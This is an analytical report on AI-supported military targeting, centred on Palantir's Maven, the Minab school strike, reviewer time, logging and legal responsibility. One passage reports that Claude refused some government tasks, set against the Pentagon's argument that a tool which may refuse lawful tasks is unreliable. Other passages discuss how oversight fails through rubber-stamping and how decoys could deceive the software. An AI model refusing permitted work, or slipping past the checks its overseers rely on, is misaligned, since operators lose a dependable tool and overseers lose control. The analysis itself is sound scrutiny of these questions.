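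Explainability would have helped only if it covered the target's record as well as the model. A list of reasons such as "naval facility" and "high priority" would have made the target look sound. An explanation that also showed the source of the label, the date of the last image and any remarks in other systems would have given an officer a reason to stop. This information is far easier to produce than a faithful account of a neural network, because the systems only have to keep and display dates and sources.

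More time for human review would have helped only if reviewers had used it to consult another source rather than reread the same entry.

### The checks Palantir added to Maven

After the strike, Palantir built new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions search for facts that would disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Sankar described them to CBS as additional AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own", according to Asianet Newsable. The Pentagon introduced a similar effort in June. Supporters of automated checks want software to compare target records with public sites such as Google Maps and refer conflicts to a person.

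These checks address the right problem. They also support the view that AI could have caught the error. Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning* reports that Sankar took a similar view in March, speculating that the inquiry would show that more sophisticated technology prevents civilian harm. But if Palantir had to add the checks afterwards, Maven probably couldn't yet do this work in February, even if staff expected it to.

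Very little is public about the results. Bloomberg's source said the new checks had already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging but hard to assess without numbers. A buyer would want to know what share of the software's flags are correct and, most importantly, what share of wrong records it misses. Palantir can't measure the second from live use because nobody knows which records are wrong, but it could plant several hundred outdated records in a copy of the database and count how many the software finds. According to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026), the company had made civilian protection part of its case to a divided Washington by November, so it has a commercial reason to publish such a test if the results are good.

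How well the checks work will depend on their sources. Software that rereads the same MIDB entry can find contradictions within it, but it needs recent images, maps or directories to discover that a consistent entry is ten years out of date. Those sources can be wrong too, and an enemy who knows that American software consults public maps could mark a barracks as a school. So when a source conflicts with the entry, a person should investigate further, and the software shouldn't remove the target automatically.

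The new checks could also encourage the reliance that the officials described. Staff who wrongly believed in February that Maven would flag stale records would now see it flag some of them. Unless they know what share it misses, they may take the absence of a warning as proof that the record is correct and stop comparing the images themselves.

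## How faster targeting changes human review

A reviewer with an hour for each target can compare old and new images, search a public map and ask where the database entry came from, but a reviewer with a minute can do little more than look at the screen. The time available depends on how many targets software such as Maven sends to reviewers, and the published figures for that measure very different things.

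### What the throughput figures count

The figure of 1,000 an hour began as a goal for human decisions. In 2024 Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped firing units would make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. C4ISRNET, a defence technology outlet, described 1,000 tactical decisions an hour as the "ultimate goal". The Army Times headline *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* referred to targets instead of decisions. Crediting Maven with 1,000 recommendations an hour mistakes this goal for a measurement of the software's output.

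The daily figures come from Katrina Manson, the reporter who wrote the history of Maven. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), she said the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. "Process" could mean anything from storing a detection to preparing a strike. CSIS cites an unnamed official in her book who said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models made it five times faster again. The fivefold increase matches the rise from 1,000 to 5,000, so it may be the same estimate rather than separate confirmation.

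Strike counts are firmer because the US government announced them. After at least 1,000 targets were struck on the first day in Iran, the administration put the total at 11,000 on the war's 32nd day, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). That averages about 340 a day. At 5,000 a day, the forces would have reached the total in just over two days. Either the strikes were limited by something other than finding targets, such as aircraft, weapons or political decisions, or the 5,000 includes many objects that nobody was ready to attack.

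It is also unclear how much of the opening day's total was due to software. CSIS calls the total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson was more careful, telling Hendrix in an interview that the number "doesn't have to be because of AI".

In a clip broadcast by Democracy Now!, Palantir's Shyam Sankar said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, while in Iran one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, that person averaged about five minutes per target. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar meant the comparison as praise. The speed would be reassuring only if many other people then checked the same targets.

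Other claims are about how long a single step takes. After an early Scarlet Dragon exercise, an Army officer reported that AI had cut decision time in a simulated fight from as long as five hours to one hour and made decisions more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. C4ISRNET reported that by 2024 staff could complete a "target pass", apparently the handover of a target from one unit to another, in under a minute. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper of Centcom, who wrote during the war that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, while humans will always make the final decisions. None of these figures measures how long anyone spent deciding whether a target was lawful.

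### How much time each reviewer has

If N people share R nominations an hour, and k of them must check each one, the time for each check is:

seconds per check = 3,600 × N ÷ (R × k)

The targeting cell in the Scarlet Dragon exercises had 20 people. If a cell that size had to review 1,000 nominations an hour, with one person checking each, a reviewer would have 72 seconds per nomination. If two people had to check each one, every reviewer would have 36 seconds. At the daily figures, reviewers would have far more time.

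| Nominations | One check each | Two checks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | about 29 minutes | about 14 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | just under 6 minutes | just under 3 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 72 seconds | 36 seconds |

These results assume that all 20 people work around the clock, do nothing but review, and spend the same time on every nomination. In a real cell, people also have to choose weapons, talk to pilots and brief the commander, and they need time to sleep. If only 5 of the 20 review targets, and they spend 80 percent of their time on it, then at 1,000 nominations an hour each nomination gets about 14 seconds of review, or 7 seconds per check if it is checked twice.

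More staff would help, but the military would need many more reviewers. If 1,000 nominations arrived each hour and each received two ten-minute checks, 333 reviewers would have to be working at any moment, or about 1,000 people over three shifts. That is half the 2,000-strong staff that Maven supposedly made unnecessary.

Reviewers can also spend more time on some nominations than on others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 nominations are obvious mistakes, such as buses and farm trailers, and an analyst can dismiss each in 10 seconds. If each nomination is checked once, the 20 reviewers then have more than five minutes for each of the other 200. This is the most charitable reading of the Army's goal, and it is reasonable because dismissals counted toward the goal.

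Earlier filtering has a similar effect. If software or a junior analyst discards 900 nominations beforehand, the 20 reviewers have 12 minutes for each of the remaining 100. But they see only the nominations that pass the filter. Those may include a school that an old record lists as a naval facility, and the discarded ones may include an enemy launcher that is about to fire.

In batch approval, a commander who spends ten minutes on a list of 50 targets gives each an average of 12 seconds. That can be reasonable if the targets are vehicles in one convoy that analysts have already examined. If they are unrelated buildings, he is in effect approving the work of whoever compiled the list, so their review time matters more than his.

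According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence journal, 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds per targeting decision. That figure is the length of a day divided by 1,000, so it would be the time per decision only if one person decided every strike in turn and nobody had started before the first day. In practice, many people work in parallel and staff prepare fixed targets in advance, though planners for the Iran campaign reportedly had their preparation cut short. The figure measures the pace of the strikes and can't show how carefully anyone reviewed them.

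### Why armed forces want speed

If a review takes two hours, a missile launcher that moves within one hour will escape. It may then fire on soldiers, whom their commander has a duty to protect, or on the residents of a town. A quick strike can also be safer for civilians if it hits the launcher on an open road before the crew parks beside houses.

Speeding up one step can leave more time for another. If passing coordinates to the artillery takes one minute instead of twenty, the approving officer can watch the targeted launcher for another nineteen minutes and see who walks past.

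The oldest argument for Maven is that it saves analysts' time. Before it, teams of three analysts worked through drone video. According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* (2022), the software was meant to make a first pass so that analysts could, in theory, spend more time confirming what it had highlighted. A CSIS explainer reports that Drew Cukor, who ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. The explainer also cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Without software, nobody would see most of those images, including any that show a playground next to a target.

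Suppose a target takes 100 minutes under Cukor's old division, 97 for collecting data and 3 for analysis, and software cuts the collecting to 10. The staff can now analyse the target for 30 minutes and still finish in less than half the time, or they can keep the 3 minutes of analysis and move on to the next target after 13. The commander's demand for targets largely determines which they do.

A surplus of nominated targets could protect civilians. If a force can strike 340 targets a day and has 5,000 to choose from, it can pick those with the fewest people nearby. The law already requires this choice when targets offer a similar military advantage. This works only if someone ranks the targets by danger to civilians as well as by military value, and if the records behind the ranking are accurate.

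The case for speed is strong for moving targets but much weaker for buildings, since a barracks will still be there next week. An attacker may want to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can empty them, but the checks do not have to be rushed. Staff can check fixed targets months before a war and recheck them shortly before the strike.

### The Air Force exercises of 2025

The best public measurements of speed come from a series of US Air Force exercises in which crews with software competed against crews without it. The second took place near Las Vegas in the summer of 2025. Six companies and one military team watched battle-management crews at work and then built tools to match aircraft and weapons to an already identified target. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced 10 options in about 8 seconds,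 while the human crews produced 3 in about 16 minutes.

Some of the software's options were unusable. Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the work, said that it had proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, for example. He blamed the mistakes partly on the exercise lasting only two weeks, which left too little time to build in checks. He expected that a person would have to review the options for the foreseeable future.

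He gave no error rate, but the Air Force released figures for the third exercise, held later that year. It judged 97 percent of the best software's options viable and tactically valid. People working on complex problems took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met the same standard. The comparison somewhat favors the software, because it sets the best program against human crews in general and the Air Force was judging its own project. Still, the human figure is a reason not to assume that people are careful when they work slowly.

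The time saved also depends on how long people take to check the options. In the second exercise, the crew with software could have checked all 10 of its options and still finished sooner than the crew without it only if each check took less than about 95 seconds. At two minutes each, the checks would have taken 20 minutes, longer than the other crew needed to write its 3 options by hand. Crews can avoid this delay by checking only the two or three most promising options, as long as they have a good way to choose them.

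The exercises tested the choice of a weapon for a given target, so they provide no evidence about whether software or people are better at deciding that a building is a barracks. An unusable weapon option is also often easier to spot than a misidentified target. A crew member can see from the window or a forecast that it is cloudy, but no similarly quick check would show that a man with a suspicious phone record is a mechanic.

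### What reviewers lose when they hurry

In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), the legal scholar Jessica Dorsey describes how haste affects the rule of proportionality. She accepts that AI tools can improve commanders' awareness and sometimes protect civilians, but she is concerned that they reduce a legal and moral judgement to a number. One of her examples, which predates AI, is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needs approval from someone more senior.

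Suppose the limit is five and the software estimates that a strike on the launcher will kill three people in the nearby houses. The officer may approve the strike himself, but the law also requires him to ask whether three deaths are excessive for this launcher. He can compare three with five in a second, but to judge whether the deaths are excessive he has to know what the launcher is for, what else could stop it and what the commander is trying to achieve. When the queue is long, he'll be tempted to assume that three deaths aren't excessive because they're under the limit.

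Dorsey argues that people have underestimated this risk because they think of the software as a mere tool whose errors a human will correct. Her paper is a legal argument and doesn't measure how often officers take the shortcut. An estimate of deaths is also better than none, and an officer who had to guess the number himself might do worse. But she is right that correction takes time, so a government can't rely on human review to make the software safe while cutting the time for review.

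Some considerations in a targeting decision are never expressed as numbers. According to a War on the Rocks article, British doctrine has a legal adviser consider whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser consider whether it should go ahead. In the article's hypothetical example, an enemy commander is in a compound beside a revered cultural site and is about to leave. A strike would be lawful, but the commander is in secret contact with a faction exploring a ceasefire. The officer has to decide quickly, and a casualty estimate does not account for the value of those talks.

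Manson's account of an Army artillery targeter shows how accepting a system's suggestions can become a habit. GZERO Media reports that he was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" on potential targets, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and nothing indicates whether the targets he accepted were wrong. He may also have been confirming detections, an early step, rather than approving strikes, but an officer later in the process may assume that someone checked each detection carefully. The targeter's behaviour fits the laboratory finding that people check less when a system is usually right. The reported 20-second checks on Lavender's targets suggest that orders can also lead people to check less.

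*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, including researchers and representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None came from the Pentagon or Palantir, which are best placed to know how long officers spend on each target nomination and how many they reject. Those two figures would be a good test of the witnesses' warning. For example, if 5 percent of nominations are wrong and an officer rejects only 2 out of 1,000, he is missing nearly all of the mistakes.

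Faster targeting can increase harm even when review doesn't get worse. Suppose a force strikes 100 targets a day and 2 percent of the strikes are mistakes. New software halves the error rate but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day, so the number of mistakes rises from 2 a day to 10. A faster campaign may also end sooner, and if the force had a fixed list of 1,000 targets, the software would halve the total number of mistakes. That benefit depends on whether commanders stop at the end of the list or ask for another one.

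### Slowing only some decisions

An army could keep the speed where it matters and slow down elsewhere. The simplest rule is a minimum review time, with an approval button that stays inactive for, say, two minutes. With two checks per target, 20 reviewers could then approve no more than 300 targets an hour, however many the software produced. The rule is easy to enforce, but it doesn't ensure that an officer spends the two minutes reviewing the target. The delay is more useful before the reviewer sees the software's label, as in one of the cognitive forcing designs, because she then has a reason to look at the image and form her own view, instead of mostly using the time to agree with the label.

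Limiting the number of nominations per reviewer deals better with fatigue. If a reviewer may check no more than 40 nominations in an eight-hour shift, each nomination gets up to 12 minutes, and checking 1,000 targets a day twice each requires 50 reviewers a day. A commander who wants more targets has to find more reviewers. He could evade the limit by submitting a list of 50 buildings as one nomination, so the rule would have to count each building and person separately.

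Stricter checks for targets near civilians concentrate review time where a mistake would do the most harm. If 200 of 1,000 targets are near civilians and get two 30-minute checks each, while the other 800 get two 5-minute checks each, the work takes about 333 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 28 people. Giving all 1,000 the longer checks would take about 83 people. Reserving the longer checks for targets near civilians looks feasible and is the most promising of the three rules.

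The weakness of separate quick and slow review queues is that somebody has to sort the targets first. A rule that relied on the target database would have sent the mislabelled Minab school to the quick queue. It would be safer to make the slow queue the default and move a target to the quick one only on fresh, positive evidence, such as same-day video of a launcher on an empty road. A target known only from an old record, a building with no recent image or a person flagged by a score would stay in the slow queue.

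Software could do some of the checking. A War on the Rocks article proposes using AI as a "live red team" that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It also calls for governments to agree now on which judgements must remain human. The article acknowledges that questioning the AI can use up the time it saves, and that software that sorts the options may determine which ones a commander sees. Such a program would be most useful if it gave the officer one specific doubt to resolve, such as a map that shows a clinic at the target's address. If it raised general objections to every target, officers would soon click past them.

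Any of these rules needs an exemption for emergencies, because a strike on a launcher that is about to fire can't wait for a 30-minute check. The law allows this because it requires only feasible precautions. But commanders will most want to use the exemption on the busiest days, when reviewers are most likely to make mistakes. The exemption should therefore depend on a threat that an officer can name, such as a crew raising its launch tube, and not on the length of the queue, so few buildings would qualify.

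## Records, investigations and responsibility after a strike

Traceability, the ability to reconstruct which data, software versions and people produced a decision, depends on what the system saved at the time. For example, an officer who skips a 30-minute check because an enemy crew is raising its launch tube may later have to show that the crew existed, and without a stored image, investigators have only the officer's account.

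### What a usable record holds

| What the system stores | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs and the date of each | They can't tell an outdated picture from a misread one |
| Model version and settings | They can't rerun the software that was in use |
| Output and confidence | They can't compare the recommendation with the decision |
| Explanation and warnings on the screen | They can't tell whether an officer ignored a warning or never had one |
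| Time each person spent | A four-second approval looks like a ten-minute one |
| Changes people made | A person's edit looks like the software's output |
| Who approved, and on what authority | Nobody in particular has to answer for the decision |

The record has to preserve the screen as the officer saw it when making the decision, because databases change and the decision has to be judged by what the officer could see. A stored explanation can be good evidence of what the officer read even if it misdescribes how the model worked. For a language model, the system has to keep the question, the reports it retrieved and the answer, because the same question can produce a different answer the next day.

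Storage is a weak reason not to keep a record of every target nomination. If each record took 50 megabytes, 5,000 nominations a day would fill 250 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Tampering is a more serious problem. A unit could send a copy of each entry to another command as soon as the system writes it, so that nobody could alter the original undetected after a bad strike.

### Three explanations for one wrongful strike

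In a hypothetical case, a missile hits a lorry carrying irrigation pipes and kills the driver and two farm workers. The software had identified the lorry as a launcher and proposed it as a target, an analyst had accepted the proposal, and an officer had approved the strike.

Suppose the record shows that the image was 30 hours old. The image shows a real launcher, correctly labelled, but the launcher drove away before the lorry parked in the same place. This is a data error, so investigators would ask who let an old image into the queue as if it were current, and whether the officer could see its date.

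Now suppose the image was 20 minutes old and shows the lorry, which the software scored at 0.91. Investigators run the stored version of the software on 200 images of pipe lorries, and it labels 60 of them as launchers, so the error is in the model. If the acceptance tests included no pipe lorries, the testers have to explain why. If the tests revealed the fault, whoever approved the system has to explain that decision.

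Or suppose the software scored the lorry at only 0.55 and warned that the tube might be a load of pipes. The analyst changed "possible launcher" to "launcher". The officer approved the strike after four seconds, with the warning on his screen and nothing else in the queue. His approval looks negligent because the warning gave him a good reason to stop.

One missing entry can make these cases indistinguishable. If nobody kept the old version of the model and the current one scores the lorry at 0.20, the supplier can cite the new score while the unit insists that the old software misled it. If the log omits the analyst's edit, her mistake looks like the model's. If it doesn't show whether a warning appeared, investigators can't tell an officer who ignored one from an officer who never saw one.

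A time entry of four seconds is strong evidence that the officer didn't check, but ten minutes may only mean that he left the window open while he did something else. Officers who know that the system times them may leave it open on purpose.

Real strikes also tend to have several causes. A complete log of Maven's part in the Minab strike might not show that the label was outdated, so a useful record has to show where a label came from.

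### Who answers for the strike

International law holds a state responsible for what its armed forces do. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I states this rule and requires the state to pay compensation where the case demands it. The 1907 Hague Convention on land war, which binds the United States, contains nearly the same rule. Relatives of the lorry driver would need to show a breach of the law, but not which officer was guilty. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as a breach. The relatives would also need a forum that could hear the claim. States often pay without admitting liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it settled with Iran over Flight 655.

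Convicting someone requires proof of their state of mind. The judges in the *Galić* trial held that an attack on civilians can be wilful if it is reckless, but not if it is only negligent. Recklessness roughly means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The officer who approved the lorry as a target in four seconds may therefore escape conviction if he never took in the warning, even though he should have taken it in. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent or knowledge, which is even harder to prove.

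Commanders can also be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and software can't commit one. If the model error killed the driver and nobody below the commander was reckless, prosecutors would have to rely on the commander's own decisions. For example, she may have kept using the detector after three reports that it confused pipes with launch tubes.

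Military discipline covers much of the conduct that criminal courts can't punish. American military law punishes neglect of duty, and a general can reprimand an officer or remove him from command without a trial. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital but charged none of them with a crime, and it punished nobody over the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

Suppliers mostly answer to their customers. In 1992 a US appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of people killed on Flight 655 against the government and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*'s combat system. The court reasoned that such claims should not arise from wartime combat. People harmed by a faulty detector would probably face the same obstacle. The purchase contract is therefore an important way to hold suppliers accountable, and a careful buyer would use it to require the supplier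 to keep old model versions, report known faults and open its own logs to investigators. Such records would help to test Palantir's denial that its software was at fault at Minab.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap. On his account, people are responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it will behave. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour once it is in use, so its makers and operators can't fully predict it, and it would be unfair to blame them for everything it does.

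Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits what would be a war crime, the programmer may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets, and the commander couldn't foresee or control its choice. The machine can't be punished in any meaningful sense. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that it would be unethical to use these weapons.

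The usual reply is that commanders take responsibility when they choose to use a system they know is unpredictable, just as someone who releases a dangerous dog in a park does. The state remains responsible in any case. This reply is stronger for decision support than for the weapons Sparrow describes, because a person approves each strike and could refuse.

The person who approves a strike must also be able to refuse it for a reason. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as understanding, the power to intervene and traceable responsibility. They trace this idea to a philosophical theory in which people are responsible for an action if it came from their own decision process and that process responds to reasons. An officer with 14 seconds and an unexplained score can barely respond to reasons. If his superiors set that pace, much of the responsibility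 moves up to them.

The remaining responsibility gap is narrower than Matthias and Sparrow feared, but it still matters. Ten people may each make a mistake too small for a criminal court to punish, and together those mistakes may kill a hundred children. The state can still owe compensation and a general can still lose his job, but there may be no individual a court could fairly convict.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worries about the opposite problem, that one person will get too much of the blame. In a 2019 paper she used the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested to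 the operators that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many early accounts still blamed the operators.

The Centcom staff who reportedly took the absence of a warning from Maven as a good sign were in a similar position. The Pentagon is legally correct that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. Elish is concerned about what happens if investigators stop at the operator. The record can prevent this only if it also covers the people who chose the pace, the settings and the training.

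### The United Nations findings on Minab

The UN Human Rights Council created a fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022. On 17 September 2026 the mission published its findings on two American strikes from the first day of the war, on the Minab school and a sports centre in the town of Lamerd. It found reasonable grounds to believe that both were war crimes. This is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court requires. According to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*, the investigators interviewed 73 people for a report that also covered Iran's crackdown on protesters, and used satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission can't bring charges, but national or international prosecutors can use its work.

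On Minab, the mission found that the United States hadn't updated its targeting data or confirmed that the building was a military objective. It concluded that this "went beyond mere negligence" and made the attack indiscriminate. In its view, US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* reports that the mission inferred recklessness partly from statements by President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissing practices for avoiding civilian harm.

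The finding that the US failed to take feasible precautions looks well supported, because the building was recognisable as a school and the attack wasn't an emergency. The mission also concluded from the repeated hits that the school was the "intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile. But that conclusion doesn't show that the people who aimed the missiles knew the building was a school.

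Recklessness is harder to establish from outside. One analyst may have suspected that the building was a school, while the officer who approved the strike saw only the label "naval facility". Together they would have had the relevant knowledge, which counts heavily against the state, but a prosecutor would have to show what one particular person knew. A good log contains that kind of evidence, but the mission didn't get it. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the investigators wrote to Washington three times and received no reply.

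The Pentagon declined to comment on the report. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, said the Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The closest thing to an official admission came earlier, on 19 May, when, according to Shalev, Admiral Cooper of Centcom conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

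### Who can see the records

In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, Marijan (2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own people understand its systems, from external transparency, which lets outsiders examine them. She expects armed forces to accept internal transparency far more readily and considers a full outside audit unlikely. Some secrecy is justified because details of how a system works could help an enemy feed it false data. A log showing which images American analysts found convincing would be especially useful to someone building decoys.

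The risk of helping an enemy deceive Maven doesn't apply to everything in the Minab file. An enemy would learn very little about how to do that from the date of the last image, the number of people who reviewed the target or the time they had. The military released a redacted report of more than 3,000 pages on the Kunduz hospital attack about seven months after it happened. Nearly nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon still hadn't stated the cause, according to an Atlantic account relayed by 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026).

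Investigators have had access to both files and people. They interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a related intelligence review. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told The Straits Times that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest.

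In July, lawmakers publicly demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The House committee's version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has language with a similar aim. However, the Pentagon decides when the report is complete, so it could delay the start of the House's 30 days indefinitely. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

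Legislators have also had trouble seeing the campaign for themselves. A memo of 3 March ended Pentagon support for congressional visits to Centcom's region unless Hegseth personally approved them. 72news.ru reports that he or his department turned down members of both parties.

Families of American soldiers have had better access to investigations. An Iranian drone killed six soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. In mid-November, the Army briefed at least three of their families on its investigation, and one relative said her briefing lasted about three hours, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. The report runs to nearly 400 heavily redacted pages and isn't public, and several relatives were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. Even so, the Army shared an inquiry from the same war with people outside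 the chain of command. The families in Minab appear to have received no comparable briefing, and no charge or reprimand over the strike there appears to have become public.

A workable compromise would be to appoint an inspector with full clearance who doesn't report to the command that carried out the strike. The inspector would read the complete logs and publish the type of error, the age of the evidence and any safeguards that staff skipped. Outsiders would still have to trust the inspector, but that is easier than trusting the unit that fired.

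### What a supplier may demand

A supplier can try to prevent misuse by limiting how customers may use its product. The AI company Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon, and the two have been in court since March 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's version of events. The Pentagon began using the company's Claude model in March 2025 under a special policy for government. That September, it insisted on access for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 4 March 2026, four days into the war in which US forces were using Claude through Maven, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

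The Pentagon argues that a commander can't safely plan around a tool that may refuse a task, and that a private company shouldn't decide whether the military may carry out a lawful one. Anthropic argues that it stated its limits openly, that Congress wrote the law with hostile foreign actors in mind, and that the government was punishing it for speaking about AI safety.

Courts have split over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the government used two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under one law as invalid and as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that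 Anthropic may have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

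The majority's concern about control has some merit because Anthropic trains the model and Claude had refused some government tasks, although the company later resolved those problems. But the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment, and the court relied partly on the company's theoretical ability to push updates. The Pentagon would reduce that risk if it stored every version, tested each update before installing it and logged every refusal, because it would then be much more likely to discover a new restriction before an operation than during one.

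As far as is publicly known, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have stopped the Minab strike, because people approved the target. The dispute matters for decision support because it may affect what other suppliers feel able to ask for. Under the majority's reading, a supplier that built a ban on scoring individuals as targets into its model could face the same label. A contract that only required the military to keep logs should be safer because it wouldn't restrict what the software does, though no court has considered such a clause.

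Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems, while agencies outside the department may still use it under the appeals court's ruling.

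## What civilian-harm records show about AI-supported targeting

A good log can show who made the mistake behind one strike. Records from many strikes could also show whether AI-supported targeting makes strikes more accurate and spares civilians, which is the main claim its supporters make.

Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews Katrina Manson's history of Maven and relays claims from two people who worked on the project. One wrote that the ten civilians killed by an American drone in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. That strike didn't involve Maven. The other, who witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defence official called Maven a "better layer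 of protection" for civilians. By then the Pentagon had cut its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 40 staff to nine.

*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), from the American research centre CNA, reviews thousands of incidents to establish how civilians were harmed. In one, a pilot matched a threat report to the wrong location and fired on civilians and friendly troops. Software that compared the two locations might have caught the mistake.

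Maven's makers, however, mainly wanted to save soldiers' lives and seem to have given civilian casualties little attention, according to Inside Story's review of Manson's book. A Google engineer who opposed the project complained, "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how."

### Somalia before and after Maven

The only public before-and-after comparison is an analysis of US strikes in Somalia, published by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version, reports that Maven's AI reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017. The first three rows below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of The Intercept's version. The last row is the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

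| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike for about 19.

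The rise in the rate from one in seven strikes (about 9 of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153) could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least that large would appear roughly one time in four.

The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon, according to Bot Mutiny. A Palantir spokesperson said Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reply as quoted doesn't address the Somalia figures.

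### Why the comparison can't isolate AI

The rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017 President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Somalia's newly elected president gave the Pentagon a "blank check" on where and when to strike, according to an unnamed adviser quoted in The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The US command for Africa, AFRICOM, maintains that it coordinates strikes with the Somali government.

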